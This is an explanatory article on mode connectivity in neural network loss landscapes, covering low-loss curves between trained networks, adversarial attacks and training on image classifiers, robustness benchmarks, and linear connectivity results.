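# Mode Connectivity in Neural Network Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness

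## Weights, losses and adversarial examples

Mode connectivity means that two neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same task, can usually be connected by a curve between their weights along which every network performs about as well as the two at the ends. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs, often imperceptibly, to make it fail. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how well the networks along such curves withstand these attacks.

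Most of the experiments use small image classifiers, which give a picture a score for each class on a fixed list. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits. MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, serve as comparisons.

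### A network as a point in weight space

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 classifier can have anywhere from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of weights. A list of all their values gives the coordinates of a single point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Moving from one point to another changes the network's weights but not its design.

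The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average loss over the training images gives every point in weight space a height, and researchers call the resulting surface the loss landscape. Training starts at a random point, estimates the slope of the surface from a small random batch of images, and takes a short step downhill. It repeats the estimate and the step many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling. The low-loss point where training ends is called a mode.

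Two runs with different random starts end at different modes because each run descends from its own starting point and the loss surface has a very large number of minima. The random order of the batches pushes the runs further apart. Some of the minima represent the same function, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the coordinates but not the network's outputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a folk belief among researchers that training works because these many minima have very similar losses. Two runs can therefore reach almost the same accuracy with very different weights.

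### Adversarial examples and how to find them

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered images.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly, a distance measure and a limit ε, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x that the network misclassifies, and the attacker needs to find only one.

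Everything then depends on how one measures distance. Let δ be the perturbation, meaning the list of changes to the individual colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers use three measures, or norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in δ. The usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, so no colour value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. All of them may move at once.
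- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 a common limit is 0.5, while Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, train one of their networks with a limit of 1.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Its limits vary more: *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses values from 1 to 10.

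These limits allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that shifts each by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of about 96, far outside the other two limits. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can move a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A network that resists one kind of perturbation may well fail against another.

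Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the large number of input dimensions. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and sums the results. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. The limit ε stays fixed as images get larger, but the effect grows with n, so thousands of negligible changes add up to a large one.

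The same reasoning leads to an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss changes with each colour value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, one ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces this single leap with many short steps. For an ℓ∞ limit, each step is:

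xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y) ) )

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct class, L for the loss, α for the step size and k for the number of steps taken so far. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image x, usually with a small random perturbation inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓ L at the current image, that is, how the loss responds to each colour value while the weights stay fixed.
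3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each colour value by α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set (the Π in the formula). Any value more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into range.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of iterations.

Suppose a colour value starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale, with α = 2 and ε = 8. Four steps upward take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. Either way, the attacker needs to know the weights, which researchers call white-box access.

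The loss L(θ, x, y) thus has two arguments that can move, and it is important to keep them apart. An attack moves the input x uphill while the weights stay fixed. A path between two networks moves the weights θ while the data stay fixed. The two spaces meet in the robust loss: at one point in weight space, attack every image, and average the losses that result. This gives weight space a second surface above the ordinary one, and nothing guarantees that a path which is level on the first is level on the second. (Attacks of this kind, which alter the input to a finished network, are evasion attacks. They differ from backdoors, which an attacker plants during training.)

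### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training lowers the first surface. Adversarial training lowers the second, and Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted perturbation for the current network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, PGD searches for harmful perturbations, and then one ordinary gradient step updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary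 training.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with the 8/255 limit, the adversarially trained network reached 45.8%. That is a large gain, since an ordinarily trained network keeps almost none of its accuracy under such an attack, but the adversarially trained network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

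Later work has improved both figures without closing the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The averages below come from the same paper, which measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean gap to matched ordinary network (points) |
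|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

The last column is approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and substituted a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gap under the ℓ∞ limit is 7.92 points, and the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96, though on just ten models. The leaderboard entries end in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them under the ℓ∞ limit has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, far better than the 2017 result, but it is a very large network. Small networks remain well behind. *Robust Alignment*, a 2026 paper on the trade-off, lists a well-known 2020 method with a small residual network at 81.11%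 clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, rather than a defect of the training method. One feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak correlations at once. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack, whereas one that relies on the single strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

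This theorem concerns an invented dataset and does not prove that photographs behave the same way. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, but the gain shrinks and then becomes a loss as the data grow. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into natural error, on images that the network already gets wrong, and boundary error, on images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the border between classes for an attack to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, lets the user choose how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

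### Why a robustness figure depends on the attack

An image that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound that falls as the attack improves. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

The bound can be badly misleading when a network has no useful gradients for PGD to follow, which is called gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist, but PGD cannot find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They judged that adversarial training with PGD does not depend on gradient masking.

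Athalye and colleagues also describe warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes failing. Researchers began to treat these signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

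Gradient masking can be unintentional. If a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network of this kind whose accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

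That set is AutoAttack. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, since PGD with a fixed step often stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other a ratio of score differences that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for all but one, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in about a quarter of cases, and one reported accuracy of 66.9% fell to 26.93%.

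AutoAttack's creators present it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

AutoAttack usually lowers the reported robust accuracy of networks trained with standard adversarial training by a modest amount. The drop was 3.00 percentage points for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues and 3.35 points for TRADES. However, much of the evidence on paths between networks rests on PGD alone. Zhao and colleagues measured robust loss with only ten PGD steps at 8/255, so their figures are lower bounds on the worst-case loss at each point of a path.

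## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks

A path between two trained networks w₁ and w₂ is a continuous function φ that assigns a point φ(t) in weight space to each t from 0 to 1, with φ(0) = w₁ and φ(1) = w₂. The straight line φ(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, which mixes the two networks weight by weight, usually passes through networks that perform much worse than either endpoint. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two VGG-16 networks (a plain design with 16 layers) on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The test error was about 7% at both ends of the line and 90% in the middle, no better than guessing among ten classes. They then found a curved path between the same two networks on which the test error never exceeded 7.01%.

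### The loss barrier

The loss barrier of a path measures how far the loss rises above the value one would expect from its two ends:

B(φ) = max over t of [ L(φ(t)) − (1 − t)·L(w₁) − t·L(w₂) ]

L is the average loss over the training images. Two networks are mode connected when some path between them has a barrier close to zero. There is no agreed cut-off for "close", so it helps to look at the actual losses.

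The theory uses a second form of the same idea, based on the set of all points in weight space with a loss of at most some level c. If a path from w₁ to w₂ stays in this set, the two networks lie in the same connected piece of it.

The definition uses loss because accuracy alone would make the property trivial for many networks. Garipov and colleagues show this with a construction for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The construction multiplies the weights of every layer by a number s between 0 and 1, and the biases (the constants that each layer adds) in layer i by sⁱ. The class scores of an n-layer network then shrink by a factor of sⁿ but keep their order, so the predictions don't change. A path can therefore run from the first network almost to the origin of weight space, where all weights are zero, and back out to the second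 network without losing accuracy. The loss rises along this path, however, because the scores of all ten classes are almost equal near the origin. There the cross-entropy loss approaches log 10, or about 2.3, which is the loss of an untrained network.

### Training a curve

Garipov and colleagues use two simple shapes. The first is a quadratic Bézier curve, which a single control point θ bends:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂

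The other is a polygonal chain with one bend, made of two straight segments that meet at θ:

φ(t) = 2[ tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁ ] for t up to 0.5, and φ(t) = 2[ (t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ ] after that

In both cases, w₁ and w₂ stay fixed and only the control point θ is trained, which has as many parameters as one network. The chain passes through θ. The Bézier curve starts at w₁ in the direction of θ and arrives at w₂ from the direction of θ, but it normally does not pass through θ, so θ need not be a good network.

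Training looks for the θ that gives the lowest average loss along the path, with t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1:

ℓ(θ) = E over t of [ L(φ(t)) ]

The loop differs little from ordinary training:

1. Place θ halfway between w₁ and w₂, so that the path begins as the straight line.
2. Draw a random t between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the weights φ(t) and load them into the network.
4. Run a batch of training images through this network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights.
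5. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), and move θ a short step in the opposite direction.
6. Return to the second step, and continue until the average loss stops falling.

The factor 2t(1 − t) is the coefficient of θ in the Bézier formula, and it enters the gradient through the chain rule. It equals one half in the middle of the path and falls to zero at the ends, so a high loss near t = 0.5 moves the control point much more than a high loss near an endpoint. When training the curve, one pass over the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

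Sampling t uniformly does not spread the samples evenly along the curve, because φ(t) moves faster in some places than in others. Garipov and colleagues preferred to average the loss over uniform t because the average over the curve's length has no tractable gradient for Bézier curves. They later measured both averages on their finished curves and found almost equal values.

Networks with batch normalisation need one more step before testing. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs inside a network using their mean and standard deviation. Ordinary training keeps running averages of these statistics for later use, but the network at a given t has none. One therefore passes the training data once through the network with weights φ(t) to collect them.

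### An example with two weights

Consider a network with one hidden unit. It multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the correct output for x = 1 is 1, the squared loss is L(a, b) = (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. Take (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) as the two trained networks. The table compares the straight line between them with the Bézier curve whose control point is (0.75, 0.75).

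| t | Straight line (a, b) | Loss | Bézier curve (a, b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 0 | (2, 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (1.625, 0.875) | 0.178 | (1.438, 0.688) | 0.00014 |
| 0.5 | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.316 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.75 | (0.875, 1.625) | 0.178 | (0.688, 1.438) | 0.00014 |
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0 | (0.5, 2) | 0 |

The straight line cuts across the inside of the bend in ab = 1, where the product ab exceeds 1. The Bézier curve follows the bend. Along it, ab − 1 = s(s − 0.25), where s = t(1 − t), and the loss never exceeds 0.00025. The network at the control point has a loss of 0.19, but the curve does not pass through it. A polygonal chain with its bend at (1, 1) does slightly worse than the Bézier curve, reaching a loss of 0.016.

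Training finds the shape of such a curve, which need not be known in advance. The control point starts at (1.25, 1.25). If the first random draw is t = 0.5, the gradient at the midpoint is 1.41 for each weight, and the factor 2t(1 − t) halves it to 0.70. With a learning rate of 0.1, the control point moves to about (1.18, 1.18). Repeated steps bring it close to (0.75, 0.75).

### The nudged elastic band

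In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found low-loss paths at about the same time, using the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics. They looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. The method approximates this path with a chain of networks, called pivots, that start evenly spaced on the straight line between the two trained networks.

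At each iteration, the method computes the loss gradient at every pivot, removes the component that points along the chain, and moves the pivot downhill using the rest. If it kept that component, the pivots would slide towards the two ends and leave the highest stretch of the path unsampled. Each iteration also spaces the pivots evenly again. An automated version, AutoNEB, starts with few pivots and inserts new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours rises well above the value interpolated from their losses.

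A Bézier curve needs one additional set of weights, while the elastic band needs one for each pivot but can follow a much more irregular route. The elastic band aims to lower the highest loss along the path, whereas curve training lowers the average loss and so can leave a short, sharp peak, which adds little to the average.

AutoNEB can still find a poor path, and one search takes about as much computation as training the network. Draxler and colleagues made poor paths less of a problem by combining paths. If the path from network A to network B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and the path from B to network C peaks at 0.03, the combined path from A to C peaks at 0.03, even if a direct search from A to C found a much worse path. They trained ten networks for each architecture, connected one of them to all the others, and then searched for alternatives to the connections with the highest peak loss.

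### How a spare unit opens a path

Some pairs of networks have no low-loss path between them. In the two-weight example, (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) are such a pair. They compute the same function, since the two minus signs cancel, but they lie on separate branches of the curve ab = 1. Every continuous path between them takes a from 2 to −2, so it must pass through a = 0, where the output is zero for any b and the loss is 1.

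Now add a second hidden unit with weights c and d, so that the loss becomes (ab + cd − 1)². The endpoints are the same two networks with the new unit switched off. In the order (a, b, c, d), they are (2, 0.5, 0, 0) and (−2, −0.5, 0, 0). The following route has zero loss at every point:

1. Move c from 0 to −2. Since d is zero, the second unit contributes nothing to the output. The weights are now (2, 0.5, −2, 0).
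2. Lower b from 0.5 to 0 while d moves from 0 to −0.5 at the same rate. The first unit's contribution falls from 1 to 0 as the second unit's rises from 0 to 1, so the sum remains 1. The weights are now (2, 0, −2, −0.5).
3. Move a from 2 to −2. It passes through zero harmlessly, because b is zero. The weights are now (−2, 0, −2, −0.5).
4. Move b from 0 to −0.5 while d returns to 0. The sum again remains 1. The weights are now (−2, −0.5, −2, 0).
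5. Move c back to 0, which gives (−2, −0.5, 0, 0).

The path relies on two facts that also hold in much larger networks. First, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the output. Second, if only the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer change, and they move in a straight line, the output does too.

Draxler and colleagues describe a similar case with the XOR problem, where a network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden units are enough to solve it, and swapping them gives an equivalent solution. With only two units, every path between these solutions passes through a network that misclassifies at least one input. A third hidden unit can take over while the other two swap, which avoids this error. They also cite earlier work by Ballard and colleagues, who found high barriers in a small network with three hidden units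 that disappeared as they added more units.

### What the theory proves

Theorems on mode connectivity extend this argument from one spare unit to whole layers. Freeman and Bruna, in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (2016), studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As Garipov and colleagues summarise the result, a curve connects the minima of such a network, and the loss along it stays below a bound that depends on the number of parameters and the smoothness of the data. The result does not readily extend to deeper networks, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that it is not a general theorem about them. Freeman and Bruna's method for constructing paths in practice worked for a small convolutional network on MNIST, but it struggled to keep test accuracy even at 80% for AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

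Kuditipudi and colleagues, in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019), studied multilayer networks and a property called dropout stability, named after dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Roughly, a network is ε-dropout stable if one can remove half the units in its hidden layers and rescale the rest while changing the loss by at most ε. A lemma in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) states that if two networks are both ε-dropout stable, a path connects them on which the loss exceeds the higher of the two end losses by at most ε. In a deep network, the condition must hold when one halves only the last hidden layer, the last two, and so on back through the network.

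For a single hidden layer, the path from network A to network B runs as follows:

1. Reduce the outgoing weights of half of A's units to zero, and rescale those of the other half to compensate. By assumption, the loss rises by at most ε.
2. Give the idle units the incoming weights of the half of B that can do B's work alone. The output does not change.
3. Reduce the outgoing weights of A's remaining units to zero while those of the copied units rise to the values they need. The output is now a mixture of two good networks' outputs, and the cross-entropy loss of a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of their losses.
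4. Use the units that have just become idle to put B's units in their proper places, and restore the rest of B.

The two-unit example satisfies the assumption with ε = 0 because its second unit does nothing, but the one-unit network cannot satisfy it because removing its only unit leaves it with none.

Real networks may not satisfy the assumption, which Kuditipudi and colleagues derive from another property, noise stability. One of their lemmas bounds the change in output when random columns of a layer's weight matrix are removed, and the bound shrinks as the layers get wider. The lemma requires that no column holds too large a share of the layer's weight and that the signal entering the layer is spread over many units. These conditions exclude networks in which a few units contribute most of a layer's output. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) judge in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes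 via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the existing theory covers only relatively simple convolutional designs and relies on strong assumptions.

The experiments agree with the theory about network size. When Garipov and colleagues widened the fully connected layers of a small convolutional network from 300 to 1,000 units, the highest loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between them. Draxler and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in loss between the minima and the highest point of the path fell from 0.095 with 12 channels to 0.058 with 96. With a second convolutional layer of 48 channels, the gap was 0.016.

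### The founding experiments

Garipov and colleagues trained two networks of each design, connected each pair with a straight line, a Bézier curve and a one-bend chain, and measured each path at 121 points. The table lists the highest value along each Bézier curve. The loss includes a small penalty on large weights, and the end values are those of the worse endpoint. ResNets are networks with shortcut connections that skip layers.

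| Network and dataset | Loss at the ends | Highest loss, straight line | Highest loss, curve | Test error at the ends | Highest test error, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 7.01% | 7.01% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.74% | 6.24% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 4.56% | 4.83% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 29.94% | 31.23% |
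| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The curves are only 1.55 times as long as the straight lines they replace for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 2.13 times as long for ResNet-158. They are also not unique. Two chains trained with different random seeds to connect the same two VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves. The method also worked outside image classification, though less well. For a recurrent network that predicts the next word in a text, test perplexity (a measure of uncertainty, where lower is better) was 78.9 at the endpoints and rose to at most 84.0 along the curve, compared with 615.7 along the straight line.

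The curves pass through networks that compute different functions, rather than only exploiting redundancies in the weights. Garipov and colleagues showed this by combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a second network further along the path. From t = 0.4 onwards, the pair did as well as the two endpoints together, which requires the pair's predictions to differ.

Draxler and colleagues also found only small rises in loss and error for deep networks on CIFAR-10. The average training loss of ResNet-20 rose from 0.016 at the minima to 0.032 at the highest point of the paths, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For a 100-layer DenseNet, a design in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, the loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026 and the test error from 4.9% to 5.1%. The ten minima for each design were distinct networks, since for ResNets and DenseNets, no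 more than 70% of the test images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another.

"Essentially no barriers" is a fair description of these results if the loss on the paths is compared with that of an untrained network. Relative to the minima, the loss rose by a factor of up to eight, and the increases on CIFAR-100 were not always negligible. For ResNet-56, the training loss rose from 0.043 at the minima to 0.298 on the path, and the test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%.

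These pairs came from identical training procedures and differed only in their random starts. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, changed the procedure as well. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change:

- batches of 4,000 images instead of 100
- the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent
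- a learning rate that falls steadily instead of in steps
- a weight penalty 100 times smaller
- larger random starting weights
- no random alteration of the training images

A one-bend chain connected the reference network to each variant within a few epochs (passes over the training data), with high validation accuracy throughout. Joining two such chains at the reference network connects any two of the seven networks. However, networks on the chains tended to overfit, and could have lower training loss than the endpoints but do worse on validation images.

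### A dispute about the endpoints

Tian and colleagues have questioned how independent the endpoints in this early work were. The code that Garipov and colleagues released sets the random seed to 1 by default, so running the training script twice as instructed produces two networks with the same initial weights. Tian and colleagues did this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and compared the trained weights layer by layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights pointing in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. With a different seed for the second network, it was below 0.08 in every layer. When they ran the curve-finding method on this unrelated pair, the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

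This does not show that the published results came from near-identical endpoints. Garipov and colleagues state that their endpoints had different random initialisations and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the fixed-seed script uses PyTorch. The failed connection is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only one pair. Readers of later work based on the released code should check whether its endpoints had different seeds.

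Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with the original settings. The highest training losses along the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with the average of 0.032 that Draxler and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may come from the detours, because the original average describes the best routes found in a search among ten networks, while Tian and colleagues list each run separately. Even so, a single run of either method does not reliably find a good path.

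### Transformers, image generators and image-text models

The alternative that Tian and colleagues propose, Low-Loss Path Finding, abandons simple curves. It walks from one network to the other in thousands of small steps. Each step has three parts:

1. Move the weights of selected layers slightly towards the destination.
2. Rescale them to restore their original variance, because mixing unrelated weights makes them smaller on average and harder to train.
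3. Train briefly until the loss is low again, and then rescale once more.

The method's success depends on the order in which the layers are moved. Moving all layers at once works for a very small network on MNIST but fails for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The walk therefore starts with a few layers and adds others in stages, generally in the order that data flow through the network. The walk produces a series of separate points, so Tian and colleagues also measured the loss along the short straight lines between neighbouring points, with 50 samples on each line, and found that it stayed low there too.

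They tested the method on ResNet-18, Deep Layer Aggregation and a compact convolutional transformer. Most current language models are also transformers. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the search at least ten times for each design, with different pairs of networks, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 every time. With more computation and careful tuning, they kept the loss below 0.006 on a ResNet-18 path. They also connected networks trained with different learning rates and weight penalties, using a further procedure that moves a network towards the origin while keeping its loss low.

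The search takes a lot of computation. For ResNet-18, it took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 and processed at least as much data as 3,584 passes over the training set, whereas training one of the endpoints took 30 passes.

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, the same group (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to a small transformer that learns addition modulo 97. The paper studies grokking, in which a network does well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training examples. Along the path the group found between two independently trained networks, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave nearly the same result. The task is tiny and has exact answers, so this result is weak evidence about transformers that process natural language.

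Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. They again had to adapt the layer order, moving matching layers from the two halves of the diffusion model together and alternating between the image and text parts of NanoCLIP. Plain stochastic gradient descent could not bring the loss back down after each move, so they used Adam instead.

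The evidence here is more limited than for classifiers. Yao and colleagues connected one pair of networks for each model, and several layers came close to their targets but did not quite reach them.

### From sampled pairs to the whole low-loss region

Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all points below a certain low loss form a single connected region. Tian and colleagues consider it plausible that all networks produced by ordinary training lie in one such region, but note that no existing theory formally supports this. Finding a low-loss path between two networks is good evidence that those two are connected, but much weaker evidence about the region as a whole.

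The samples are small. If a method connects all ten of ten separately drawn pairs, its failure rate could still be about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a method that works on 74% of pairs has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row.

They also include only networks that training reaches, and the region may contain many others. In the two-weight example, if every training run starts with positive a and b and takes small steps, it ends on the positive branch of ab = 1. All sampled pairs would then connect, even though the zero-loss set has two separate pieces. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) accordingly defines connectivity relative to a particular random training scheme rather than as a property of the loss surface alone.

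Whether networks are connected also depends on the loss level. The CIFAR-100 paths for ResNet-56 place the ten networks in one connected region at a loss of roughly 0.3. They do not show whether the networks are still connected at 0.1, although each network has a loss of only about 0.04. Failing to find a lower-loss path does not prove that two networks are disconnected at that level, because each path gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier, and a better method may find a lower one. Proving disconnection requires an argument about all paths, like the one about *a* passing through zero.

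Some evidence suggests that the connections are wider than single curves. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks. This makes it less likely that the paths are rare and narrow, but the evidence still comes from networks found by training.

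Finally, whether the loss along a path is low depends on the data used to measure it. On the ResNet-18 paths that Tian and colleagues constructed, the test loss rose even though the training loss stayed low. The loss can differ much more on altered images. Gotmare and colleagues note that networks keep working after large changes to their weights along these paths, but small perturbations of their inputs can still make them fail.

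## Straight-line connections and the reordering of neurons

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the entire straight line between them. This is much stronger than being connected by a curve, because a straight line has no control point to adjust. In the two-weight example, a low-loss curve connects (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the straight line between them has a clear barrier.

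A straight connection also shows more about the shape of the loss landscape than a curved one. A curved path shows only that two networks lie in the same connected low-loss region, which may wind through weight space. If the loss stays low along the straight line between every pair of networks in a group, the networks lie in something closer to a single bowl, and averaging the weights of any two gives a network that also has low loss.

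According to Yao and colleagues, linear connectivity commonly appears when networks share the early part of their training or when the hidden units of one have been matched to those of the other.

### Networks that share their early training

The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who wanted to know when the randomness of training stops affecting where a network ends up. Their test has four steps:

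1. Train one network from a random start for k steps.
2. Make two copies, and train each to the end with its own random order of images and its own random alterations to them.
3. Measure the classification error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks.
4. Subtract the average error of the two ends from the highest error on the line.

If the result was below two percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of random starts and training runs, they counted the network as stable.

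With k = 0, the two copies have identical initial weights and differ only in the randomness of training. The error on the line between them still rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small MNIST classifier, where it rose by less than one point. The other networks became stable early in training. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps (3% of its training) and VGG-16 after 1,000 steps (1.5%). On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable after 20% of training and Inception-v3 after 16%, as measured on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point tested.

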